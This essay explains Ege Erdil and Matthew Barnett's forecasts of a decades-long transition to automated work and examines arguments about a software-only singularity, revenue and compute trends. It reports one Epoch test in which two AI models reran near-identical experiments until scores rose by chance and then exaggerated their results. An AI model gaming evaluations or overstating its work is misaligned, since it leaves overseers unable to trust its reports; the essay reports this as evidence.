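# Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett's case for a slow, decades-long AI transition

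## Who Erdil and Barnett are, and what they forecast

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett are AI researchers and forecasters. They argue that AI will transform the world economy by taking over ordinary work, and that this will take years or decades. Many people in the AI industry instead expect AI systems to learn to do AI research, improve themselves inside a data center and far surpass human ability within months. Erdil and Barnett doubt that research effort alone can produce that much progress, because AI development also needs chips to test ideas on, data about how people do real jobs, and factories and power plants that take time to build. "Slow" describes only the transition to an automated economy, since both think growth could become very fast once machines do most of the work.

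### From Epoch AI to Google DeepMind

Erdil and Barnett both worked at Epoch AI, a research institute that measures how capable AI models are and tracks the computing power and money that go into them. Erdil's interests there included mathematics, statistics and economics. Barnett studied computer science at Berkeley and, according to the jobs site Welcome to the Jungle, had previously worked as a data scientist at the forecasting platform Metaculus and a script writer for the video channel Rational Animations. In April 2025 they founded Mechanize, a San Francisco startup, with Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch.

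Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Announcing Mechanize, Inc*, gave Mechanize's goal as "the full automation of the economy". They noted that workers earn about $18 trillion a year in the United States and more than three times that worldwide, and bet that most of the value of AI would come from doing this ordinary work. Some people who had relied on Epoch as a neutral observer disliked the move. Fortune quoted a complaint on X that Epoch's research had been feeding directly into frontier model development. Barnett had already left Epoch by then, and Erdil planned to stay about another month.

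Mechanize sells practice material for AI agents. According to The Next Web's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (2026), each training environment has a written task, a working codebase, and a grader that checks whether the agent succeeded. The agent attempts the task many times, and reinforcement learning (training by reward) strengthens whatever earned a good grade. One engineer spends about a week on each task, mostly on making the grader fair and hard to cheat. The company started with software because a program can grade code. This is much narrower than the founding statement, which promised simulations of long jobs that have no clear criteria for success and involve colleagues and interruptions. The founders knew that much was missing even in software. In *How to fully automate software engineering*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) wrote that models already beat most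 engineers on narrow coding tasks, yet engineers had to keep coding agents "on a very short leash".

In August 2026 The Next Web, following Business Insider, reported that Google was in talks to pay more than $1.5 billion to hire some of Mechanize's staff and license its technology non-exclusively. Mechanize had about 35 employees and had raised $9.1 million at a $500 million valuation. The $1.5 billion was the value of the whole arrangement, which could include license fees, salaries and payments to investors, rather than a price for the company itself. Structuring the deal this way lets Google avoid the antitrust review that a full takeover would attract.

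Google had completed its talent acquisition of Mechanize by September 12, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026). Besiroglu had joined Google DeepMind in August, and more than a dozen engineers also moved there. A smaller Mechanize continues under a new chief executive. Erdil is now a researcher at Google DeepMind too. Barnett's current job is unclear, because IT之家 says Mechanize lost its founding team but names only Besiroglu.

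Google's willingness to pay so much suggests that good training tasks are scarce, which fits the founders' view that models lack practice at real work. It is weaker evidence about the rest of the economy, since Google wanted help with coding, where its models had fallen behind.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whose show has given Erdil's views much of their audience, is also an investor in Mechanize. He interviewed Erdil and Besiroglu about these ideas in April 2025. Barnett did not take part, so the claims made in that episode are not necessarily his.

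### Three different questions

"Erdil's timeline" and "Barnett's timeline" each cover at least three quantities, though people often quote them as single numbers. A person can have a slow forecast for one quantity and a fast forecast for another.

Erdil's most frequent milestone is full automation of remote work, the point at which AI can do every job that a person could in principle do remotely. This includes jobs that people now do in an office out of habit, but not plumbing or most of nursing. The milestone is close to what many people mean by artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches humans across essentially all cognitive work.

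In a podcast that Epoch AI published in March 2025, Erdil and Barnett compared their forecasts of when economic growth in the United States or the world would exceed 5% a year for a couple of years. They also discussed growth of about 30% a year, which economists of AI call explosive growth.

Barnett's median for AI capable enough to drive 30% growth was 10 to 15 years, perhaps less, but his median for the growth itself was 20 years or slightly more. The two need separate forecasts because the capability might not lead to the growth. Barnett was only 70% to 80% sure that it would, even if the AI equaled humans at everything and was cheap to run. If *F(t)* is the probability that the capability has arrived by year *t*, and *q* is the probability that it then leads to 30% growth, the probability of 30% growth by year *t* is *q* × *F(t)*, ignoring any delay between the two. The median is the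 year in which that product reaches one half, so *F(t)* has to reach 0.5/*q*, which is between 0.63 and 0.71 for Barnett's range of *q*. His median for the growth is therefore the year by which the capability is about two-thirds likely, well after the year by which it is an even bet.

Debates about "takeoff speed" are usually about the time from AGI to superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than the best human experts in every field. Neither Erdil nor Barnett estimates the length of this interval in these forecasts, but Erdil has given probabilities for related events. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gave about a 10% chance that, at some point in the next decade, progress in AI algorithms would speed up tenfold for at least a few months while the world's stock of computing power no more than doubled. Patel (2026) reported in *AI researchers debate what we should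 do next* that by November 2026 Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion yielding AI better than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%. Neither probability implies a particular number of years between AGI and superintelligence, and a date of 2040 for full automation is compatible with a short or long gap afterwards.

### The dates, and how they have moved

In a written dialogue in November 2023 with two other AI forecasters, Ajeya Cotra and Daniel Kokotajlo, Erdil put full automation of remote work about 40 years away. On the March 2025 podcast he said about 30. He told Barnett that AI companies' revenue had been the most informative surprise. In 2023 he had thought the leading companies might need ten years to reach annual revenue of $30 billion or $100 billion, but by early 2025 OpenAI's own forecast of $100 billion by 2029 no longer looked implausible to him. He had also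 been too pessimistic about mathematics, expecting AI to take perhaps twice as long to reach a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. That error changed his forecast much less, because mathematicians are a tiny part of the economy.

A few weeks later Erdil published a median of about 20 years for the same milestone, with a 30% chance of reaching it within ten. He did not mention the earlier 30-year figure or explain the drop. He had given that figure in conversation, by adjusting an old guess, whereas he reached the new one by extrapolating AI revenue and allowing for a slowdown. But in April he cited no news since March that could have shortened a forecast by a decade.

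The new number did not entirely replace the old one. The founders spoke to the New York Times for a June 2025 article, which The Star reprinted as *This AI company wants to take your job* (2025). According to The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents*, Erdil and Besiroglu told the newspaper that agents able to handle any computer-based job were 20 to 30 years off. The April and March figures are the two ends of that range. Erdil's median in the first half of 2025 therefore seems uncertain by about ten years, too much for the difference between 2045 and 2055 to support any conclusion.

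In the table, the figures for 2023 and March 2025 come from Erdil and Barnett, the April figure from Erdil, the June figures from The Decoder and the last from Patel. The calendar years for the 2023 and 2025 forecasts are the date of each forecast plus the number of years forecast.

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Milestone | Median or range | Calendar year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Erdil | Full automation of remote work | About 40 years | About 2063 |
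| March 2025 | Erdil | Full automation of remote work | About 30 years | About 2055 |
| March 2025 | Erdil | Growth above 5% a year | About 35 years | About 2060 |
| March 2025 | Barnett | Growth above 5% a year | 10 to 15 years | 2035 to 2040 |
| March 2025 | Barnett | Growth of about 30% a year | About 20 years or slightly more | 2045 or later |
| April 2025 | Erdil | Full automation of remote work | About 20 years; 30% chance within ten | About 2045 |
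| June 2025 | Erdil and Besiroglu | Any computer-based job | 20 to 30 years | 2045 to 2055 |
| June 2025 | Barnett | Any computer-based job | 10 to 20 years | 2035 to 2045 |
| November 2026 | Erdil | "Full automation" | About 13 years | 2040 |

The 2040 date in the last row comes from Patel, who gives it as Erdil's median for "full automation" without limiting it to remote work. If Erdil meant physical work too, his revision since 2025 is larger than the table shows.

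Even on the narrower reading, Erdil's date came 23 years closer in three years. Barnett had already raised this problem on the podcast, when he asked Erdil whether any news in the past three years had made his timelines much longer. If every update shortens a forecast, the forecaster can predict the next update and ought to make it now. Erdil replied that he had not updated often enough to show a bias. He added that he had started with very long timelines, and might have guessed 200 years for 30% growth before he knew much about AI. (Barnett's early guess was the late 21st century.) Erdil's answer was fair in March 2025, but it is weaker now because both of the medians he has given since then are earlier. Still, a handful of revisions is a small sample, and they are not independent if most of them reflect a single surprise, the speed of the AI industry's growth.

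His short-range expectations have also shifted. In March 2025, to show how poorly models carried out plans, Erdil pointed out that Anthropic's model Claude had taken about 72 hours to get out of a cave in the children's game *Pokémon Red*, even though it had read many walkthroughs. In November 2026 he told Patel that by the following year he expected AI to be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online store for PC games, and to control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

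Barnett's last dated forecast is from June 2025. Erdil has since moved close to it, as his date of 2040 falls in the middle of Barnett's range for computer-based jobs. In early 2025 the two were a factor of two or three apart on growth, and they remarked that Barnett was about as far from Erdil as Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was from Barnett. Amodei then expected AI to surpass almost all humans at almost everything within two or three years. The economist William Nordhaus, at the other extreme, thought it might take more than a century, so Erdil's "conservative" 20 years was conservative only by the standards of people who work on AI.

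Erdil and Barnett disagreed about dates but largely agreed on how the change would come about. Barnett said on the podcast that most of AI's value would come from machines doing "very ordinary labor tasks", and that the popular image of a country of geniuses in a data center was misleading. Erdil agreed, saying that automating mathematics would remove one bottleneck from a process that probably has hundreds. They also agreed that models lacked the ability to act sensibly over a long task and recover when something goes wrong. Barnett's example was OpenAI's web-browsing agent, Operator, which had kept getting stuck in loops on simple errands. In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil argue that agents able to replace human workers entirely are inevitable because they will be so much more useful than tools that only assist.

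### The opposing view: AI 2027

The best-known statement of the opposite forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and several co-authors at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI systems first become superb programmers, then take over AI research. Each generation builds a better one in less time, and superintelligence arrives around the end of 2027, before AI has taken over most ordinary jobs. The New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, described the result as "some kind of machine god" that brings either a world of plenty or a threat to kill everyone.

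AI Futures Project also revises its dates, and its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives medians for AGI going back as far as 2018. But Kokotajlo has not moved toward a timeline of decades. Speaking to Patel in November 2026, he thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research during 2027, and put the chance of AI beating every human expert before 2029 above 50%. He expects AI's present weaknesses, such as needing far more data than a person does to learn something, to disappear quickly once research accelerates.

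Kokotajlo expects AI research to speed up first and the economy to change afterwards, while Erdil and Barnett expect AI to spread through much of the economy before progress can speed up that much. When Patel asked Erdil what his main disagreement with Kokotajlo was, Erdil named the software-only singularity, a feedback loop in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster on a roughly fixed stock of chips.

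## Why a fixed stock of chips might stall self-improving AI

A software-only singularity would start once AI systems could do all the work of the people who improve AI software. A company would run many copies of such a system on the chips it already owns and have them look for better algorithms. Some of their discoveries would let the same chips run more copies, or smarter ones, which would find the next improvements sooner. If each round took less time than the one before, years of ordinary progress could happen in months, without anyone building a new chip factory.

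### When the loop speeds up

Each discovery adds researchers, but it also uses up an idea, and the ideas that remain are usually harder to find. Besiroglu, Erdil and their colleague Anson Ho compared these two effects in Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, using an equation from the economist Charles Jones:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ

Here A is the efficiency of the software, E is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much additional effort helps when many researchers work at the same time. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, effort rises in proportion to efficiency, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress therefore speeds up only if r = λ/β is above 1, which means that each doubling of research effort yields more than one doubling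 of software efficiency. If r is below 1, the software still improves, but more and more slowly.

The best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine whose developers measure how much each update adds to its playing strength and count the tests they run. From these data, Besiroglu, Erdil and Ho estimated r at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, which is slightly below the threshold of 1 but does not rule out a value above it. Their median estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem solver were all above 1. But each was based on one average growth rate and a count of people publishing in the field, and none was significantly different from 1. Some were also based on the compute needed to train a model, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the compute needed to run a finished one.

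Erdil and Barnett summed up this work in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They wrote that a software-only singularity "might be about as likely as not" if researcher effort were the only input. They thought it much less likely in practice because AI researchers also need experimental compute, the computing power used to test ideas.

### The limit on research speed

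A lab with a million automated researchers and today's chips would have far more ideas than it could test. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, a number that says how easily one input can replace another. The standard formula is:

S = [w × C^ρ + (1 − w) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

S is the speed of research, C is experimental compute and L is research labor, each as a multiple of its present level. The weight w, between 0 and 1, measures how much compute matters at the starting point. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so the labor term shrinks toward zero as research labor grows. If compute stays fixed at 1, research speed can never exceed w^(1/ρ).

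Erdil and Barnett knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so they used 0.7, the economists Oberfield and Raval's estimate for labor and capital in US manufacturing. That makes ρ about −0.43 and the maximum speed w^(−2.33). Unlimited researchers would then make research about 5 times as fast as today if the compute weight w is 0.5, and about 17 times as fast if it is 0.3.

According to Erdil and Barnett, an elasticity of 0.7 is enough for any software-only singularity to fizzle out before efficiency has improved tenfold. The cap alone does not imply this, because it limits the speed of research but not the total progress. A lab working at 5 times the normal speed can keep finding improvements for years, and how far it gets also depends on r.

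The table below uses both formulas to check the claim. It assumes that software initially improves threefold a year, the low end of Erdil and Barnett's estimate of the current rate, and that unlimited automated researchers arrive all at once. It also sets λ to 1, which means researchers do not get in each other's way.

| Research speed | r | Time to a tenfold gain | Time to a hundredfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
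| 5 times today's | 1 | 1.6 years | 18 years |
| 17 times today's | 1 | 6 months | 5.4 years |
| 5 times today's | 2 | 9 months | 3.3 years |
| 17 times today's | 2 | 3 months | 1 year |
| Threefold a year continues, with chips and staff still growing | – | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |

If r is 1, Erdil and Barnett are roughly right. The first tenfold gain in software efficiency comes early, but the hundredfold gain comes later than it would if current trends continued. If r is 2 and the compute weight is 0.3, software becomes a hundred times as efficient in a year, which is not a fizzle. So their claim about "any" singularity is too strong even if 0.7 is the right elasticity.

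It is also far from what people who take the loop seriously assume. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, allows for 6 to 16 tenfold gains in efficiency before software reaches its effective limits. But both that range and Erdil and Barnett's 0.7 are assumptions fed into their respective models.

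### Do experiments hold research back?

Erdil and his co-authors have better evidence than the manufacturing figure. In the Epoch AI article, Erdil and Barnett noted that AI had the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress of the software fields they compared, each at about three to four times a year. In the 2025 interview with Patel, Besiroglu said that traditional software had improved by about 30% a year, close to the pace of hardware, and that progress in AI software sped up when growth in AI compute did. He also pointed out that new algorithms tend to come from labs with many chips and seldom from universities. Several of the most important algorithms were ways of using chips better. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, let more of the training run in parallel.

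Patel doubted that the matching growth rates showed cause and effect. They may not, since money flowing into AI could have paid for both more chips and more researchers. He also gave examples of labs that beat richer rivals, such as OpenAI's early success against Google DeepMind. Erdil replied that this was compatible with his view. If research needs both compute and good judgment, a lab can run short of either, and a badly run lab will waste its chips.

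Patel's other objection is harder to answer. Researchers need experiments, and compute is only a means of running them. Better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so a lab could run more of them on the same chips. If doubling efficiency doubled both the number of AI researchers and the number of useful experiments, neither input would become scarce. The elasticity would then stop mattering, and the loop would again depend only on whether r is above 1.

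In their Epoch AI study, Besiroglu, Erdil and Ho wrote that software progress might not do much to reduce the compute that experiments need. Erdil later gave a reason to expect this, arguing that most of the important innovations work only at large scale. A lab may be able to train last year's model with a tenth of the compute, but that does not help if a new idea can be tested only in a training run that occupies most of the lab's chips. His argument is plausible for some kinds of innovation, but he did not say what share of software progress comes from ideas that work only at large scale, and the strength of Patel's objection depends on that share.

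AI researchers have given mixed answers about how much compute limits their progress. Most of those interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* said the main constraint on faster progress was the time experiments take to run. But Patel cited a survey by Kokotajlo that seemed to show that compute matters less. Kokotajlo had asked AI researchers how fast they would progress with one thirtieth of their compute, a fraction he chose because automated researchers might work 30 times as fast as people. The researchers he surveyed expected to make about a third of their normal progress.

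This answer cannot settle the argument, because it fits very different elasticities:

- If σ is 1, the formula becomes S = C^a × L^(1−a). One thirtieth of the compute gives a third of the progress when the compute exponent a is 0.32. Research speed then has no cap.
- If σ is 0.7, the same answer implies a compute weight of 0.18 and a cap of about 53 times today's speed.

Both versions also predict the same result for a lab that gets 30 times as much research labor and no new chips. It is like 30 labs that each have one thirtieth of the compute and make a third of the normal progress, so in total it moves 10 times as fast. The versions differ only beyond that point. With 1,000 times the labor, research is about 107 times as fast if σ is 1 and about 33 times as fast if σ is 0.7. Taken at face value, the survey supports a large speedup with either elasticity.

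Erdil did not take it at face value, because a researcher who imagines losing most of their own compute can still learn from colleagues and competitors who have kept theirs. Nobody has seen what happens when a whole industry has 30 times less compute, and Erdil thought people had poor intuitions about it. Besiroglu added that some labs give their teams different mixes of staff and compute, but have not published the results. He said even those results might not help much, since labs avoid the very lopsided mixes that would reveal the elasticity.

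Even without a cap, a singularity would not be guaranteed. When σ is 1, fixed compute still weakens the loop, because only the labor part of research grows. The condition becomes r × (1 − a) > 1, where a is the compute exponent. With the survey's value of 0.32 for a, r would have to be above about 1.5. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* uses a compute exponent of about two thirds, which cuts the effective returns to a third of their value and puts them below 1. It proposes collecting better data, for example by giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets.

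### Evidence from inside the labs

By late 2026 AI was doing a substantial part of AI research, so the argument no longer had to rely on examples from chess engines and factories. Patel reported that Anthropic's model Claude, by the company's own measure, "led" more than 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the effect in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews, and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They found that the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined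 benchmark index grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reported that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This is the most direct evidence so far against Erdil's view, but outsiders cannot check the most relevant part. METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) noted that the redactions covered the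 analysis of bottlenecks.

Anthropic's stock of chips also grew during the acceleration. Its spending on compute was growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That total includes more than research, but Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argued that research compute must have grown too. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to buy them more compute for testing their ideas. Allowing for the growth in research compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

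Tadepalli illustrated the point with a formula in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling research speed on fixed chips would then take about 3.5 times as much labor, while quadrupling research compute would nearly double the speed with no extra labor. The second figure overstates what compute can explain, because Anthropic's compute was already growing quickly before October 2025 and only an increase in that growth could explain an acceleration. Tadepalli also inferred the growth in research compute partly from Anthropic's incentives. Still, METR's result concerns AI and chips growing together, and Erdil and Barnett never doubted that this could produce fast progress. The result doesn't show how much of the speedup would remain if the stock of chips stopped growing.

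Outside the companies, there was less sign that people were finding better algorithms faster. In August 2026, METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* compared public records of several kinds of discovery. Discoveries of security flaws had accelerated sharply and mathematical results somewhat, but discoveries of optimizations had not accelerated dramatically. AI companies may be keeping their best optimizations secret.

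Epoch AI tested whether models could do a whole research project alone, which the loop requires. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a better method for the later stages of training. Human researchers had recently published such a method, but neither model had seen the paper or could use the internet. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's improvement on a generous reading, and 15% after adjusting for how much its method slowed training. Its gains seemed to come from copying older techniques. Fable 5 produced no real improvement. Both models reran almost identical experiments until they got better scores by chance, and both exaggerated their results.

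More thinking alone would not have fixed every problem. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, showed signs of having memorized the human paper and still failed to match it, so carrying out an idea was hard even when the models didn't have to invent it. But this was one task with one target method, and it tested whether AI can replace a researcher. It is weak evidence about how far a million good automated researchers would get before running out of compute.

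In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer published more internal data, a chart showing that the company's pretraining loss has fallen over time (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Pretraining is the first stage of training, on large amounts of text, and the loss measures how well a model predicts text at the end of it. Kaplan wants AI companies to work together on shared measures that could help them avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. Loss can fall because of more compute, better algorithms or better data, so the chart alone does not show how much progress would continue on a fixed stock of chips.

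### How the odds have moved

In early 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030 (Patel 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). He changed his mind partly because of METR's findings, but the speed of AI's progress in mathematics was also a major reason. AI is very good at problems where a computer can check the answer, and he thinks much of AI research is like this, because a lab can measure whether a new method trains a better model.

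Critics replied that choosing good measures and building the data to train on them is most of the work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel agreed that data matters a lot. A study he helped fund, covering models from 2019 to 2026, found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better model designs did. But the data had improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter it and generate synthetic text, and he expects AI to be able to do that work. If he is right, the data shortage that Erdil stresses is partly a shortage of research effort, at least for pretraining.

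In April 2025, Erdil called his arguments against a software-only singularity "not very strong" and said that it would be about as likely as not if they failed. He gave a tenfold acceleration 10% odds. If that acceleration could happen only if his arguments failed, his estimates imply that he gave them roughly a one in five chance of failing.

When Patel asked again in November 2026, Erdil put the chance of a software-only singularity over the next three years at 10% to 20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. In April Erdil had estimated the chance of a milder event, a tenfold speedup lasting at least a few months at some point within a decade. In November he meant a loop that continues through many tenfold improvements and packs perhaps ten years of progress into six months, which is twenty times the normal speed. He gave this more extreme event odds at least as high over a much shorter period,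 so he almost certainly takes the possibility more seriously than he did in April. He still thinks the evidence is too weak to call it the likely outcome.

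## Why automating all remote work could take decades

Unless AI research suddenly speeds up, the date of full automation depends on the ordinary pace at which AI improves and spreads. Erdil estimates the date from the AI industry's revenue, the abilities AI still lacks, and the computing power needed to do everyone's remote work. Data from 2026 make the revenue-based date about a decade earlier. They do less to settle the other two estimates, which depend mostly on assumptions about what AI needs.

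### What revenue growth implies

No benchmark measures how much remote work AI can do, so Erdil extrapolated revenue instead. He chose the chipmaker Nvidia because it publishes quarterly accounts and sells to large technology companies as well as AI labs. To find the revenue that would correspond to full automation, he estimated what people now earn from work that they could do remotely:

- Workers receive about 60% of US economic output.
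- Jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of US wages, according to the economists Dingel and Neiman. That comes to about $7.4 trillion a year.
- The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the same share worldwide would be about $30 trillion.
- Most other countries have fewer such jobs, so Erdil lowered the figure to $20 trillion.

Nvidia's annualized revenue in late 2024 was about $157 billion, so it would have to double seven times. The table below illustrates this, assuming the first doubling takes a year. If the growth rate then falls by a fraction f with each doubling, every doubling takes 1/(1 − f) times as long as the one before. The last column restarts the calculation from October 2026, using Nvidia's growth rate at that time.

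| Growth rate | Time from late 2024 to $20 trillion | Predicted annualized revenue, October 2026 | Date of $20 trillion, starting again from October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 7 years | $528 billion | 2032 |
| Falls 30% per doubling | 26 years | $466 billion | 2040 |
| Halves per doubling | 127 years | $432 billion | 2068 |

Erdil expected something like the middle row. Nvidia's annualized revenue had risen by about $20 billion every quarter since early 2023, so its percentage growth was already falling. He also pointed to internet companies as a precedent. Their revenue doubled about once a year in the 1990s but, by his count, has doubled at most twice since then, after inflation.

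He wrote that the exact rate of slowdown did not matter, because any slowdown would lead to a timeline of several decades. But in the same illustration, a 10% fall per doubling gives about 10 years, and a 20% fall gives about 15. The fall has to be about 25% for the total to reach 20 years.

Nvidia's revenue in the quarter that ended in October 2026 was $115.8 billion, a rate of $463 billion a year. This is almost exactly on the 30% path, but Nvidia's growth has been speeding up. Revenue grew 103% in the last year, compared with 73% on the 30% path. Applying the same rule from these figures gives 2040 instead of 2051. Erdil's median in November 2026 was also 2040, which may be a coincidence.

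The speedup may not last. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), Nvidia forecast revenue of $130 billion for the following quarter, which has an extra week. Adjusted for that week, the forecast is only about 4% above the previous quarter. It may be too low, though, because it leaves out sales of data center computing chips to China and companies often forecast cautiously.

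The AI labs grew even faster until the summer. You and Bye (2026) reported in *An update on AI's most important number* that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion by August 2026. They suggested that coding agents might have caused a one-time jump, as ChatGPT did in 2023.

There are now some signs of a slowdown. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, down from 144% in the second (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its projections (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*, 2026). Two quarters are too few to show whether this is the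 long slowdown Erdil expects or a pause.

The $20 trillion threshold is also doubtful, because it assumes that AI will earn about as much as the people it replaces. If competition pushed the price of the work down to a tenth of today's wages, full automation would bring in only $2 trillion. At its current growth rate, Nvidia's revenue would reach that in about two years. Prices are already falling. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. But Nvidia's revenue comes from companies that buy chips before they earn anything with them. If those companies are too optimistic, its revenue will rise faster than automation does.

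### Abilities that evolution made hard to copy

Erdil relies on Moravec's paradox, rather than revenue, to explain why automation should be difficult. The paradox is the observation that tasks that are easy for people, such as handling objects, are often hard for machines, and vice versa. He attributes this to evolution. Animals have been perceiving, moving and pursuing goals for hundreds of millions of years, so evolution has had time to make brains very good at these things. Mathematics and chess are recent, and skill at them did little to help our ancestors survive.

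Erdil used chess to show how one might tell the two kinds of task apart. A typical club player is rated about 1200, and a world champion about 2800. Chess programs needed roughly 100,000 times as much computing power and software progress to get from the lower rating to the higher one. Human brains differ far less than that in size and energy use. If evolution had optimized people for chess, the gap between weak and strong players would be much smaller, as it is in sprinting.

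When people differ enormously at a task, human performance is probably far from the limit, and machines can surpass it fairly easily. Evolution has probably optimized people more for tasks that nearly everyone does competently. Barnett suggested testing AI on one such task, assembling IKEA furniture. Erdil acknowledged counterexamples and called the pattern a tendency.

The argument is a better guide to the order in which AI will master tasks than to the dates. If people differ little at a task, a fairly small improvement could take AI from worse than almost everyone to better than almost everyone, so years of poor performance would give little warning. In *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025), Erdil himself had warned against judging future AI by its current weaknesses, and reproduced a 2016 table of AI capabilities that did not mention programming, mathematics or image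 generation.

Besiroglu tried to estimate when AI would gain the missing abilities. He told Patel in April 2025 that AI had gained roughly one major ability every three years: complex games, then language, then abstract reasoning with code and mathematics. Over the same decade, the computing power used to train the largest models had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten), or about three per ability. He thought AI might still need to stay coherent over long tasks, act independently, and understand images and sound as well as people do. But computing power could grow by only three or four more orders of magnitude before data centers, power plants and chip factories took up a large share of world output.

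At one every three years, the three missing abilities would take nine years, which is not a multi-decade timeline. But if each requires three orders of magnitude more compute, the affordable growth in compute would be enough for only one. The long timeline therefore depends on counting by compute, and on the assumption that each new ability will need the same proportional increase as the last. The number of missing abilities also depends partly on how one divides them up.

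Patel doubted that teaching models to act independently would take that much compute. Turning a language model into ChatGPT took about 1% more compute, and the training that taught models to reason was also a small fraction of the total. He thought a model that already knows a great deal might likewise need little extra compute to learn to act on its own. Besiroglu replied that adding reasoning seemed to take little compute only because years of work on chips, data and efficient models had come first. Erdil added that AlphaZero, which taught itself Go and chess, had also looked like a base for general intelligence, but people who tried to extend its methods to mathematics had little success.

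A year later, Patel's view looked right for some kinds of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes two large software projects in which AI agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful human work. The agents wrote tests, ran them, and kept fixing what failed, so they could recover from bad decisions. Redwood got these results with better instructions and software to coordinate the agents, and did no new training.

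On an AI research task with few easy improvements left, similar agents made between a few days and slightly over a week of progress. They were poor at finding good ideas and choosing which to pursue. Redwood's researcher thinks this judgment is improving much more slowly than the general ability to act as an agent. So AI can now persist at a long task when it can check its own work, but is much less dependable when it must decide for itself what counts as good.

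### How much computing power the work would need

Even a capable AI needs chips to run on. Erdil expects that AI will at first need at least as much inference compute, the computing power used to run trained models, as the brains of the people it replaces. He estimated one brain at 10^15 operations per second, or about 10^25 for everyone alive. In late 2024, all of Nvidia's data center chips together could do about 4 × 10^21 operations per second.

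Erdil then looked 20 years ahead. If chips keep improving at the present rate, a dollar will buy about 3 × 10^20 operations. Spending $10 trillion a year would buy 3 × 10^33 operations a year, or about 10^26 per second. That is ten times the total for human brains, a margin that allows for AI software being less efficient than the brain.

To get there, the world's computing power would have to grow by about 66% a year, but recent growth is much faster. Nvidia's data center revenue grew 2.1-fold in the year to October 2026. If we assume that a dollar also buys about 20% more computing power each year, computing power grows about 2.5-fold a year. The fourfold row uses Epoch AI's 2026 estimate for Anthropic's spending on compute, which is probably too high for the whole industry.

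| Growth in computing power | Equals all human brains | Ten times all human brains |
|---|---|---|
| 1.66-fold a year (Erdil's implied rate) | 2040 | 2045 |
| 2.5-fold a year | 2033 | 2036 |
| Fourfold a year | 2030 | 2032 |

But the world could not afford the faster rates for long. Nvidia's data center revenue is now about $430 billion a year, and at its current growth rate it would reach Erdil's $10 trillion by early 2031. Computing power would then be about a tenth of the total for human brains. If spending stopped growing and chips kept getting 20% better each year, computing power would not match that total until around 2038, even if no chips wore out. Faster growth today therefore moves Erdil's date by only a couple of years.

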